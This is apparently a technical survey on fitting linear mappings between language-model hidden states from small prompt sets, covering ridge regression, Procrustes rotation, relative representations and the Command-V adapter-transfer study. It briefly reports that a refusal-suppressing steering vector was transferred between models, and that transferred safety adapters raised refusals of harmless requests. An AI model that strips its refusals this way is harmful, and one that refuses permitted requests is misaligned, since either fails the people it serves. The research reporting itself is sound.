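# Generalisation of linear representation mappings fitted on small sets of prompts

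## What a representation mapping is and what it is used to claim

A representation mapping is a function that estimates the internal vectors of one neural network, or of one of its layers, from those of another network or layer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute between input and output, fit these functions on recorded examples to compare language models and to transfer tools from one model to another. The function is usually linear plus a constant, which takes little compute to fit and is too simple to do much computing of its own. Researchers often have few examples, sometimes a few dozen prompts, while a linear function between vectors with thousands of entries has millions of adjustable parameters. With so few examples, it is easy to find a mapping that fits them but harder to tell what the fit implies about the models.

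### Hidden states and layers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers updates these vectors in turn, and a final step converts the last vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. The hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

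A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write the update as

h_{l+1}(x) = h_l(x) + F_l(h_l(x))

where x is the prompt, l is the number of the layer and F_l is whatever that layer computes. Two components do the computing. Attention brings in information from the hidden states at other token positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms each position by itself. A hidden state is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, a running sum that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream.

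They also point out that the individual coordinates of this sum have no special status. One could rotate every hidden state in a model, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same outputs. Coordinate 17 in one model therefore has no reason to correspond to coordinate 17 in another, even if both models learned the same things from the same text. Comparing the two models requires a translation between their coordinate systems.

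### Paired examples and the fitted mapping

Suppose a researcher runs one sentence through Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google that split text into tokens in the same way. At each token position, the smaller model has a hidden state of 2,304 numbers and the larger model has one of 3,584. These two vectors form one paired example. Pairs can also come from two layers of a single model, in which case one run supplies both vectors. The source is the model or layer whose states the mapping takes as input, and the target is the one whose states it should produce.

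The mapping itself is affine:

h → Wh + b

Here h is a source state, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. For a mapping from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, W has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 8.3 million entries. The fitting set consists of the prompts whose pairs the researcher uses to estimate W and b. Held-out prompts are not in the fitting set and do not influence any choice made while fitting.

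Two numbers usually describe how well the mapping does. For N pairs with source states hᵢ and target states tᵢ, the mean squared error is

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Whᵢ + b − tᵢ‖²

(some authors also divide by the number of coordinates). Its size depends on how long the target's vectors are, so it means little across models. R² removes the scale by comparing the error with the spread of the target states around their mean t̄:

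R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖Whᵢ + b − tᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖tᵢ − t̄‖²

A perfect mapping has an R² of 1, and a mapping that returns the mean vector for every prompt has an R² of 0. Definitions vary, though. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) divide by the squared length of the target states without subtracting the mean. Under that definition, if the mean vector's squared length is nine tenths of the average squared length, a mapping that always returns the mean scores 0.9 without using the source. Interpreting a high R² therefore requires knowing the denominator and the prompts used to compute it.

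### What people do with mappings

Researchers use mappings to read an early layer in the terms of a later one, for instance to see which next token the model already ranks highest halfway through its layers. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens do this. Researchers also compare two models by measuring how much of one's hidden states a simple function of the other's can reproduce. A third use is to take a probe (a small classifier that detects some property from hidden states) or a steering vector (a vector added to hidden states to change behaviour) from one model and apply it in another.

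Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred both probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Bello and colleagues did the same with a vector that suppresses refusals, and reported that the mapped vector worked like one made in the receiving model.

When a mapping is used to compare two representations, its direction matters. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations count as functionally similar only if a working mapping exists in each direction. A layer's computation always maps its input to its output, but it may discard information, and then no mapping can fully recover the input from the output.

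### Three claims of rising strength

Papers that report a good mapping may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the mapping closely predicts the target model's state from the source model's state. A stronger claim is that the target model still behaves correctly when it continues from mapped states instead of its own, which researchers test by stitching the two models together. The strongest is that the mapping represents the computation that produced the states, so that both models have computed the same things about the prompt and an explanation of one also applies to the other.

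A mapping can predict most of the variance in a target model's hidden states and still lose the information the model uses. Suppose a target model is trained to classify statements as true or false, and its hidden state has only two coordinates. The first tracks the length of the statement and has variance 99, but the later layers ignore it. The second is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so it has variance 1 when both are equally common, and the later layers classify by its sign. A mapping that recovers the length coordinate perfectly and always returns 0 for the truth coordinate misses only 1% of the total variance, so its R² is 0.99. But the target's accuracy on the mapped states is no better than chance.

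Now suppose the source has one coordinate for length and one for topic (+1 for geography, −1 for history), but none for truth. If every geography statement in the fitting set happens to be true and every history statement false, least squares will map topic onto truth. R² is 1, the target classifies every mapped state correctly, and held-out prompts collected in the same way give the same perfect scores. But a true statement about history is classified as false, because the source contains no information about truth. The claims about prediction and function therefore hold for prompts of this kind, but the claim about processing is wrong.

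In real networks, the linear mapping that best predicts a layer's states may not preserve the network's function. Csiszárik and colleagues took pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and fitted linear mappings between corresponding layers by least squares. At several layers, the accuracy of the stitched network collapsed. When they instead trained a mapping of the same form on the stitched network's output, accuracy on one of the architectures (ResNet-20) was nearly perfect. An adequate linear mapping therefore existed, but minimising squared error had not found it. When this training started from the least-squares solution, R² fell while the network's performance improved. R² could not have risen, because training started at the lowest possible squared error, but the result shows that a network can perform well without the best prediction.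 Squared error gives more weight to directions along which the states vary more, and the later layers may depend on different directions.

Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports on 48 crosscoders, which are dictionaries of features learned jointly from two models' hidden states. Their training error was almost unrelated to how much the reconstructed states improved the model's use of tools (r = 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.36). This is only indirect evidence, because crosscoders are not linear mappings. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that mapping four models' states into a shared space and back preserved 98 to 99% of their variance, with a negligible change in next-token loss. High R² and good function often occur together, but *NinaXander* (2026), which joins frozen models from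 different families, treats the R² of its linear mappings as an auxiliary indicator and uses stitching as its main evidence that they work.

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration of the gap between function and processing. Smith and colleagues trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale, which it did with 99% accuracy. They then trained a linear connection, or stitch, from the colour network into the digit network, using only colour patches. The combined network sorted the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, although the input contained no digits. Random vectors grouped into ten clusters also worked, because the later layers of the digit network needed only ten separable groups. Smith and colleagues conclude that a successful stitch is no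 evidence that two networks capture the same information.

Their connection was trained on class labels, not paired states, which gave it unusual freedom. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared the two ways of fitting on image models. Within a single network, each layer should match itself best. Mappings trained on the task matched a layer to itself in 64% of cases for one architecture and 24% for the other, while mappings fitted to paired states did so every time. The task-trained mappings tended to produce vectors unlike any that the target network produces itself, yet the target still classified them correctly. Fitting to paired states removes much of that freedom, but it doesn't prevent the confusion of topic with truth, which can arise whenever the two coincide in the fitting set.

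A mapping between two layers of one model can also have a high R² without capturing anything the layers in between do. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the later state is the earlier state plus what those layers added. If they added little by comparison, a mapping that only copies its input will have a high R².

### Estimation error and approximation error

Even the modest claim about prediction can fail for two separate reasons. Let W* and b* be the best affine mapping for a given kind of prompt, the one that unlimited examples would yield, and let Ŵ and b̂ be the mapping that a researcher actually fitted. On new prompts of the same kind, the expected squared error splits exactly in two:

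E‖Ŵh + b̂ − t‖² = E‖W*h + b* − t‖² + E‖(Ŵ − W*)h + (b̂ − b*)‖²

The cross term vanishes because the errors of the best affine mapping average to zero and are uncorrelated with h. The first term on the right is the approximation error, which remains however many examples one collects. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having too few examples and shrinks as one collects more of the same kind.

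Approximation error arises when the true relation is nonlinear, or when the target state depends on information that the source state lacks. The second case is common between layers, because attention can bring information from other token positions into a later state, and a mapping from one position's vector cannot supply it. Between models, error can also arise when the target model's states have more dimensions than the source model's. For example, mapped states from Gemma-2-2B can vary along at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma-2-9B.

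Bello and colleagues give a reason to still expect a small error. They hypothesise that models with the same tokenizer and training data share one set of features. If u is the shared feature vector for a prompt, the source model represents the prompt as P_S u + b_S and the target model represents it as P_T u + b_T. The linear part of the mapping is then W = P_T P_S⁺, where P_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P_S. But P_S compresses u into fewer dimensions, and the pseudoinverse cannot recover the lost part. The mapping is therefore exact only if the target representation does not depend on that part, or if that part is constant across the prompts in question.

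The results of Chen and colleagues suggest how large the remainder can be. When the larger model used states mapped from Gemma-2-2B, its next-token loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 on its own states and 2.52 for the small model alone. The researchers fitted their mappings on 180,000 web texts, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the gap. They trained the mappings to minimise squared error, so some of the gap may come from that objective rather than from the affine form.

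With a small fitting set of, say, 50 prompts and one state from each, every target coordinate has 2,305 adjustable parameters and only 50 equations to satisfy. Unless the source states are degenerate, some mapping satisfies all the equations exactly, even if someone shuffles the target states among the prompts or replaces them with noise. An R² of 1 on the fitting set therefore results from having more parameters than equations and carries no information about the models.

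The 50 states also vary along at most 49 directions. Along the other 2,255, the unseen directions, the data leave W undetermined, so the mapping's behaviour there comes from the fitting procedure. The number and variety of pairs matter, not just those of prompts. Balogh and Jelasity fitted their paired mappings on 100 images, but each image gave their vision transformer 64 patch positions, and the states were only 192 numbers wide.

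Held-out prompts reveal estimation error, because a mapping that has only memorised its pairs will do badly on them. If they come from the same collection as the fitting prompts, they cannot reveal the topic-and-truth mistake, since both error terms are averages over one kind of prompt and W* changes with the kind of prompt. A small fitting set also makes that mistake more likely, because some combination of 2,304 source coordinates will separate the true statements from the false ones in a set of 20, whether or not the source model represents truth.

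## Choosing the form of the mapping and fitting it

A researcher has to decide which hidden states to pair before solving for W and b. Solving for them cannot correct a bad pairing. Trying several pairings and keeping the best is part of the fitting, so it must not use the held-out prompts.

### Matching layers and tokens

The usual rule matches layers by relative depth. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the rule pairs layer 13 of the smaller model with layer 21 of the larger. Bello and colleagues follow this rule because they expect a linear mapping to exist only where similar features are active in both layers, and layers at different relative depths behave differently.

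It is less clear which depth works best. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most consistent similarity between models at middle depth and fits its mappings there, although its mappings are small nonlinear networks. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that affine mappings preserve performance on tasks such as classification only in the last one or two layers. Both may be right, since they used different tests. But final states are one step away from the next-token probabilities, and models trained on similar text should produce similar probabilities. A good mapping at that depth is therefore weak evidence that the models reached their outputs in the same way, as *Ventriloquist LLMs* also concludes.

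One could instead try every pair of layers, but the two Gemma models have 1,092 pairs, and with only 50 prompts the best pair's score will be partly due to luck. Another option is to use many layers at once. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) collects the final token's state from every layer of both models and learns a mapping between the two collections. Bello and colleagues suggest mapping all source layers to one target layer when different features may be active in the matched layers. Using all the source layers makes a shortage of examples worse, because a single matrix from all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B to one layer of Gemma-2-9B would have about 215 million entries.

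Token positions match one to one when both models use the same tokenizer. With different tokenizers, one model may split a word into two tokens and the other into three. The simplest remedy is to use only the last token of each prompt, which yields one pair per prompt. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) does this with small language models. Pairing all positions where a token from each model ends at the same character can yield more pairs. This works for models that process text from left to right, because both representations in a pair are then computed from the same text.

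Murphy and Brostow (2026) avoided the problem in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* by using only words that are a single token in all five of their model families. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 passed this and a few other filters. None of these remedies makes the models themselves more alike, and *Ventriloquist LLMs* found that success still depended on how compatible the tokenizers were.

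### Centring and scaling

Let h̄ and t̄ be the mean source and target states over the fitting set, and let xᵢ = hᵢ − h̄ and yᵢ = tᵢ − t̄. Working with these centred states removes b from the problem. Once W is known, b = t̄ − Wh̄ restores it. To carry over a steering vector δ, b is unnecessary, because it cancels:

W(h + δ) + b − (Wh + b) = Wδ

Scaling matters more for some forms of mapping than for others. Ordinary least squares gives the same predictions after a source coordinate is multiplied by ten, provided there are enough examples to determine W. Ridge regression does not, because it penalises large entries of W, and a coordinate with large values needs only small entries. An orthogonal mapping cannot change lengths, so if one model's states are typically five times as long as the other's, the researcher must either fit a separate scale factor or rescale the states first. *Do Probing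 and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses its orthogonal mapping only for probes and cosines and scales each transferred direction to unit length, so the difference in length doesn't matter there, though it would for a state that later layers of the target have to process.

### Solving for the matrix

The rows of the matrix X are the n centred source states, and the rows of Y are the target states. The source width is p and the target width is q, so W is a q × p matrix.

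**Ordinary least squares** minimises Σᵢ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖². Its solution is

W = YᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹

Ordinary least squares assumes only that the target state is roughly a linear function of the source state. It does not require angles and distances in the two spaces to agree, and it fits a separate regression for each target coordinate. The solution uses the inverse of the source covariance matrix, which exists only if the centred source states vary along all p dimensions of the source space. This requires at least p + 1 pairs of source and target states. With fewer pairs, software usually returns the best-fitting matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries, which maps any direction orthogonal to all the centred source states to zero.

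**Ridge regression** adds a penalty λ‖W‖²_F, where ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ is the ridge strength. The solution becomes

W = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

which exists for any λ above zero. Suppose v is one of the principal directions of the source states, along which the squared coordinates of the n states sum to σ². Ridge multiplies the least-squares effect of v by σ²/(σ² + λ). It therefore leaves directions of large variation almost alone and shrinks the effect of the others towards zero. This assumes that small entries are more plausible than large ones, and that directions of little variation are mostly noise. The second assumption can fail, as with the truth coordinate in the earlier example.

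An equivalent formula, W = Yᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹X, requires inverting only an n × n matrix, which is 50 × 50 for 50 pairs. Under this formula, every centred output Wx is a weighted sum of the centred target states in the fitting set, so a ridge mapping fitted on 50 pairs can produce target states that vary along at most 49 directions. *StateBridge* (2026), a method for passing hidden states between language-model agents, gives this as a reason to prefer an orthogonal mapping. *StateBridge* aligns hidden states to token embeddings, and with ridge the mapped states would stay within the span of those embeddings at every λ.

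**Reduced-rank regression** minimises the same squared error as least squares but limits W to rank r, so that all the information passes through r numbers. One first fits the unrestricted Ŵ and computes its predictions XŴᵀ. If the columns of V_r are the top r right singular vectors of these predictions, the solution is

W = V_r V_rᵀ Ŵ

This assumes that the part of the target state predictable from the source lies close to an r-dimensional subspace. Limiting the rank does not by itself make up for having too few examples. If Ŵ already fits all the target states exactly, its predictions equal the target states, so V_r contains only their principal directions, whatever the source states were. Adding a ridge penalty avoids this.

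*PRISM* (2026) uses a simpler relative of this method to transfer interventions between language models that call tools. It reduces each model's states to their top k principal components, fits a ridge regression from the source components to the target components, and converts the predictions back to full target states. The mapping has rank at most k, but here the regression also uses only k source components, so a source direction with low variance is lost even if it predicts the target well.

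**Orthogonal Procrustes** allows only rotations and reflections. For equal widths, W must satisfy WᵀW = I. The lengths of the mapped states are then fixed, and minimising squared error amounts to maximising Σᵢ yᵢᵀWxᵢ. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance (up to a factor of n):

YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, W = UVᵀ

When λ is very large, the ridge solution approaches YᵀX/λ, which has the same singular vectors as the Procrustes solution but keeps the singular values in Σ, where Procrustes sets them all to 1. For unequal widths, Murphy and Brostow use the same Procrustes formula with the thin decomposition, as does *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A mapping into a wider space then preserves all lengths, while one into a narrower space has to drop some source directions.

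Procrustes assumes that the two models arrange their states in the same shape. A rotation fits perfectly only if the distance between any two source states equals the distance between the matching target states. A good fit on the fitting set is therefore somewhat informative even with fewer pairs than dimensions, unlike a good least-squares fit, but it still needs to be compared with the fit on shuffled pairs. On late-layer word vectors, Murphy and Brostow measured a Procrustes similarity of 0.77 between language models, and 0.40 after shuffling. With only a few dozen pairs, the shuffled figure could be higher, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, so a rotation can line up one small set of them with another.

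The forms differ greatly in how many numbers the data must determine, not counting b:

| Form | Widths | Free parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted (least squares, ridge) | 3072 → 4096 | 3072 × 4096 = 12,582,912 |
| Rank 32 | 3072 → 4096 | 32 × (3072 + 4096 − 32) = 228,352 |
| Length-preserving | 3072 → 4096 | 7,862,784 |
| Unrestricted | 2048 → 2048 | 4,194,304 |
| Orthogonal | 2048 → 2048 | 2048 × 2047 / 2 = 2,096,128 |

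Ridge regression has as many parameters as least squares, but its penalty limits how freely they vary, so its parameter count overstates its flexibility. Requiring the mapping to be orthogonal only halves the count, but it is a much stronger assumption than that reduction suggests. Having fewer parameters also gives no information about how the source behaves in directions absent from the fitting set.

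### What a rotation loses

Murphy and Brostow compared ridge regression with Procrustes rotation on 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. They mostly mapped one vector per word, computed from the model's derivatives rather than from hidden states recorded on prompts. They fitted the mappings on 6,000 words, then steered the target model with mapped vectors for 300 other words and measured how closely the effects on the rest of the vocabulary correlated with those of the target's own vectors. At middle depth, the correlation was 0.85 for ridge and 0.78 for Procrustes. The gap was similar for mappings fitted to hidden states, at 0.89 for ridge and 0.81 for Procrustes.

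Most of that gap came from stretching. Rescaling the source vectors to have equal variance in every direction, rotating them, and then giving them the target's variances raised the correlation at middle depth to 0.84. This method is useful when paired examples are scarce, because only the rotation needs them. Each model's variances can be estimated from any text run through that model alone.

Some of the other experiments used much smaller fitting sets, but they don't show that a rotation always improves relative to ridge as the number of examples falls. Between video classifiers, with 318 fitting examples, the rotation achieved 98% of ridge's steering effect. Between language models and image classifiers, with nearly 600, it achieved only 84 to 85%. How similarly the two models arrange their states probably matters more here than the number of examples.

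### Small fitting sets in word translation

Machine translation researchers tested small fitting sets long before anyone mapped the states of large language models. They worked with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, fitted a least-squares mapping from one language's vectors to another's, using a seed dictionary of the 5,000 most frequent source words and their translations from Google Translate. To translate a new word, they mapped its vector and chose the word in the other language whose vector was nearest.

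On the next 1,000 words, the top English-to-Spanish translation was correct 33% of the time, and the top five included the correct word 51% of the time. With embeddings trained on far more text, these figures rose to 53% and 75%. The seed dictionary was no larger, so the gain came from better vectors.

*Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities in Monolingual Embeddings* (2017) varied the dictionary size and found that about a thousand accurate pairs were enough for a good linear mapping. Precision was much lower with fewer pairs. Incorrect pairs did less harm than missing ones, and with 2,000 pairs, precision stayed reasonably high even when half were incorrect.

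*Learning bilingual word embeddings with (almost) no bilingual data* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2017) reduced the dictionary used to fit a mapping between 300-dimensional word vectors to 25 translation pairs. From English to Italian, the accuracy of Mikolov and colleagues' least-squares mapping fell from 34.93% with 5,000 pairs to 0.00% with 25. Constraining the mapping to be orthogonal halves the number of parameters, but this alone barely helped. Three earlier methods with that constraint got at most 0.07% with 25 pairs, or one word in a test set of 1,500.

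The paper's own method scored 37.27% with the same 25 pairs. It scaled all vectors to unit length, centred them, and solved the Procrustes problem on the seed dictionary. It then mapped every English word, paired each with its nearest Italian word, and solved the problem again on this much larger dictionary. It repeated the pairing and solving until the average similarity of the pairs stopped improving, usually in fewer than 100 rounds. Five different sets of 25 pairs gave an average of 38.15%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. A random start gave 0%.

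So few pairs were enough because Artetxe and colleagues assumed that words are arranged similarly in both languages. If they are, a rotation that puts most words close to some word of the other language is probably the right one, and this closeness can be measured without a dictionary. The 25 pairs only supplied a starting point that avoided a bad local optimum, and the rest of the fit relied on the vectors of 200,000 words per language. A year later, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) removed the need for a seed dictionary in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*. As *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) explains, their method finds its first pairs by looking for words whose sorted similarities to the rest of their own vocabulary match.

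These results do not show that 25 prompts are enough to map hidden states. Self-training makes up for missing correspondences, but anyone who can run the same text through both language models can get as many pairs as they like. Prompts of a particular kind, such as examples of a rare behaviour, tend to be scarce, and self-training cannot supply them. Self-training could help someone who has large collections of recorded states from two models but can no longer tell which states came from the same prompt.

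### Anchors in place of a fitted matrix

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a matrix. They choose a set of examples, called anchors, and describe every other state by its cosine similarity to each of them. With k anchors, a state h becomes the relative representation

r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, a_k))

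where aⱼ is the same model's state for anchor j. Both models use the same anchor examples but their own states for them. If the models' states differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, r is identical in both. The method therefore makes the same geometric assumption as Procrustes with a scale factor, applied to states that already have a common centre.

Relative representations use anchors in place of a fitted matrix. Let the rows of A_S and A_T be the source's and target's anchor states, scaled to unit length. A source state h of unit length has the relative representation r(h) = A_S h, and A_T⁺A_S h converts this into an estimate of the target state, where A_T⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A_T. If the models differ by a rotation, the matrix A_T⁺A_S equals that rotation on the directions the source anchors span and is zero on directions orthogonal to them, so 50 anchors can carry over at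 most 50 independent directions. Without the conversion, a relative representation is useful only to a component trained on it, such as a new classifier, because the frozen later layers of a language model cannot take it as input.

Moschella and colleagues tested 300 random anchors on two sets of English word embeddings. They scored each word by the reciprocal of its counterpart's rank among its nearest neighbours, so a perfect score is 1. The average was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, compared with 0.00 for the original vectors. Choosing anchors that lay far apart, or near the centres of clusters, gave about the same scores as choosing them at random. Using only very frequent words as anchors lowered the 0.94 to 0.84. In a separate test with a frozen image model, accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors.

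In *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations* (2023), Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues scored 0.11 on the same word task with 15 anchors and 0.94 with 300. They then started from the 15 anchors, chose 285 more words in one space, and searched for vectors in the other that would make the relative representations agree. This raised the score from 0.11 to 0.99. As in word translation, the extra information came from about 20,000 unpaired words in each space and the assumption that the two spaces have a similar shape.

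Svendsen and colleagues replaced random anchors with learned weighted averages of many examples, which reduces noise, and replaced the cosine with an inner product that first equalises the variance in all directions. In one test, a sentiment classifier trained on a German model's relative representations was applied to a French model's representations of French reviews. With 300 anchors, its F1 score rose from 67 to 92, close to the 94 of a classifier trained on the French model's own states. The new similarity is invariant to stretching as well as rotation, but it requires the inverse of a covariance matrix. That inverse doesn't exist when there are fewer states than dimensions, and the usual fix makes the invariance only approximate. Extra unpaired text can help here too.

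### Choosing a form and its settings with few examples

Plain least squares is rarely a good choice unless the number of distinct states is well above the source width. Below that, ridge is the sensible default, because it works for any two widths and does not require the spaces to have the same shape. Its errors also tend to be moderate, because it maps a state unlike any in the fitting set to a point near the target's mean. Combining reduced rank with ridge makes sense if there is independent reason to think only a few directions matter.

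A rotation is worth trying when the two models are closely related or when the pairwise distances between their states agree well. It does not shrink the states, which helps if the target model has to continue from them, but it may map directions absent from the fitting prompts to arbitrary directions at full length. If variances differ between the models, rescaling with unpaired text before and after the rotation is probably better than the rotation alone. Relative representations are suitable when the researcher can train the component that takes them as input.

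The ridge strength and the rank should be chosen by cross-validation within the fitting set. Each part of the set is left out once, while the mapping is fitted on the rest with each candidate value and its error is measured on the omitted part. The means, scale factors and principal components must be recomputed without the omitted part each time, or information from it leaks into the fit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* instead sets aside some neutral sentences to choose the ridge strength, and uses none of its neutral sentences in the concept data. Setting sentences aside is simpler than cross-validation if prompts are plentiful.

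For ridge with one state per prompt, leaving out one prompt at a time requires no refitting. If eᵢ is the error vector for prompt i when all n prompts are in the fit, the error with prompt i left out is

eᵢ / (1 − 1/n − Hᵢᵢ), where H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

One computes the average squared length of these errors for values of λ spaced by factors of about ten, and chooses the λ with the smallest average. If each prompt supplies many token positions, one has to leave out whole prompts at a time, because neighbouring positions share most of their text and leaving them out singly would favour too small a λ. Prompts written from the same template also have to be left out together. Murphy and Brostow took a similar precaution with single words, making sure that no test word shared a stem with a word in the fitting set.

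With 50 prompts the resulting curve is noisy, so small differences in error between values of λ mean little. If the error is lowest at the largest λ tried, the mapping predicts hardly better than the mean target state, and the researcher needs more examples or a stronger assumption. Otherwise the researcher refits the mapping on the whole fitting set with the chosen λ, and only then tests it on the held-out prompts.

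## How many prompts determine the mapping

Cross-validation can find a good ridge strength for a given fitting set, but it can't provide information about directions along which that set doesn't vary. Each pair of states determines the mapping along at most one new direction of the source space. If the number of pairs n is smaller than the source width p, infinitely many matrices fit all the pairs exactly, and their outputs differ on other prompts.

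### Exact fits that disagree

Suppose source states have three coordinates. The first is 1 if the prompt mentions chess, the second is 1 if it mentions music, and the third is 1 if it is a question. The fitting set contains a question about chess, with state (1, 0, 1), and a question about music, with state (0, 1, 1). The target state has a single coordinate, which equals 1 for both prompts. Leaving out the constant b, a mapping is then a row of three numbers, and all three of these fit perfectly:

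| Mapping | Question about chess | Question about music | Statement about both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The first mapping counts topics and the second detects questions. They give different outputs for a statement that mentions both chess and music, whose state is (1, 1, 0), and the two fitting prompts provide no basis for choosing between them. Every exact fit has the form (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) + c(1, 1, −1), where c is any number. The unseen direction in this example, (1, 1, −1), is orthogonal to both source states, so adding a multiple of it to the mapping changes neither fitted output.

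More generally, let Π be the matrix that projects a source state onto the unseen directions. If W fits every pair, so does W + CΠ for any q × p matrix C, because Πxᵢ = 0 for every state xᵢ in the fitting set. Most software returns the pseudoinverse solution, which has the smallest sum of squared entries and is the third mapping in the table. Its rank is at most n. Like ridge regression, it maps every unseen direction to zero, which is a cautious choice, but the fitting set provides no evidence for it.

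Gradient descent can't learn how the matrix should act on directions that are absent from the fitting prompts. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) prove in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent on the squared error converges to the pseudoinverse solution if it starts from zero. If it starts from a random matrix, the steps never change how that matrix acts on the absent directions, so the fitted mapping keeps its random initial values there.

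If the true relation is exactly linear, with matrix W*, the pseudoinverse solution's error on a new state x has the same size as W*Πx, where Πx is the part of x outside the span of the states used for fitting. One can measure the relative size of this part without the target model by running new prompts through the source model and computing ‖Πx‖²/‖x‖². A large ratio means that the mapping ignores much of what distinguishes the new prompts, but a small one does not guarantee a small error, because the ignored part may still matter to the target.

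### 1,030 prompts and a matrix of 12.6 million entries

*Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) used the pseudoinverse to transfer behaviours between language models. The method takes an adapter, a small trained module that changes a model's hidden states, from one model (the donor) and applies it in another (the recipient). At each chosen layer, it converts the recipient's state into the donor's space, computes the change the adapter would make there, converts this change back, and adds it to the recipient's state. The converters are matrices without a constant term, fitted on the last-token states of 1,030 prompts from LIMA, a collection of varied user requests.

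The converter from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B maps vectors of width 3,072 to vectors of width 4,096. The 1,030 pairs give 4,218,880 equations (1,030 × 4,096) for 12,582,912 unknowns (3,072 × 4,096). The converter therefore has rank at most 1,030 and maps at least 2,042 of the 3,072 input dimensions to zero. The converter in the opposite direction maps at least 3,066 of its 4,096 input dimensions to zero.

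As in the earlier example of 50 prompts, the mapping has enough unknowns to fit any target states exactly, even shuffled ones, so the error on the fitting samples should be zero if the source states are linearly independent. If both sets of states are independent, a round trip to the other model's space and back also returns the fitting states exactly, but it removes the unseen part of any other state.

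Wang and colleagues nevertheless report a non-zero error on these samples but don't explain it. They saved the states in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, but this rounding alone would not prevent an exact fit. A more likely cause is the pseudoinverse calculation, which discards directions whose singular values are tiny compared with the largest. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, that cut-off can remove directions with real variation. Computing the converter or its outputs at low precision would also leave an error, as would duplicate source states with different targets. Whatever the cause, the error probably reflects numerical details more than the similarity of the models.

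One figure in the paper shows test loss, for every pairing of donor and recipient layers in the two Llama models. Later layers are harder to predict. Matching layers by lowest error mostly selected the earliest recipient layers available, and these matches did not perform well in downstream tasks. Wang and colleagues matched layers by relative depth instead. The losses are not scaled by the spread of the target states, so the figure doesn't show how much better the converters are than a constant prediction.

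The stronger evidence is what happened to the recipient's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained adapters to refuse harmful requests disguised by fictional scenarios, then tested them on 2,000 such requests. They also tested 221 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones:

| Recipient | Measure | Original | Trained directly | Transferred adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 36.85% | 28.55% | 20.40% |
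| Llama-3.2-3B | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 31.30% | 12.20% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals of harmless requests | 1.36% | 2.26% | 4.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refusals of harmless requests | 3.17% | 8.60% | 14.48% |

The transferred adapter reduced unsafe answers in both models, and by more than direct training did in the 8B model. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests by more than direct training did. The 3B model refused 32 of the 221 harmless requests after transfer, compared with 19 after direct training and 7 originally. For the 8B model the counts were 10, 5 and 3, which are too small to support a firm conclusion. The extra refusals may occur because the converter blurs the difference between harmful and harmless requests, or because the adapter acts more strongly in its new model. The paper's results don't separate these explanations.

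Wang and colleagues also transferred adapters that make a model reason step by step. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose markedly in every model they tested, but up to 28.8% of answers broke the requested format. Some answers switched language and a few were nonsense. Direct training also often increased format failures, so the converters didn't cause all of them. In the preprint, they claimed that the method "matches or exceeds" direct training, but in the conference version (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) they claim only that it matches.

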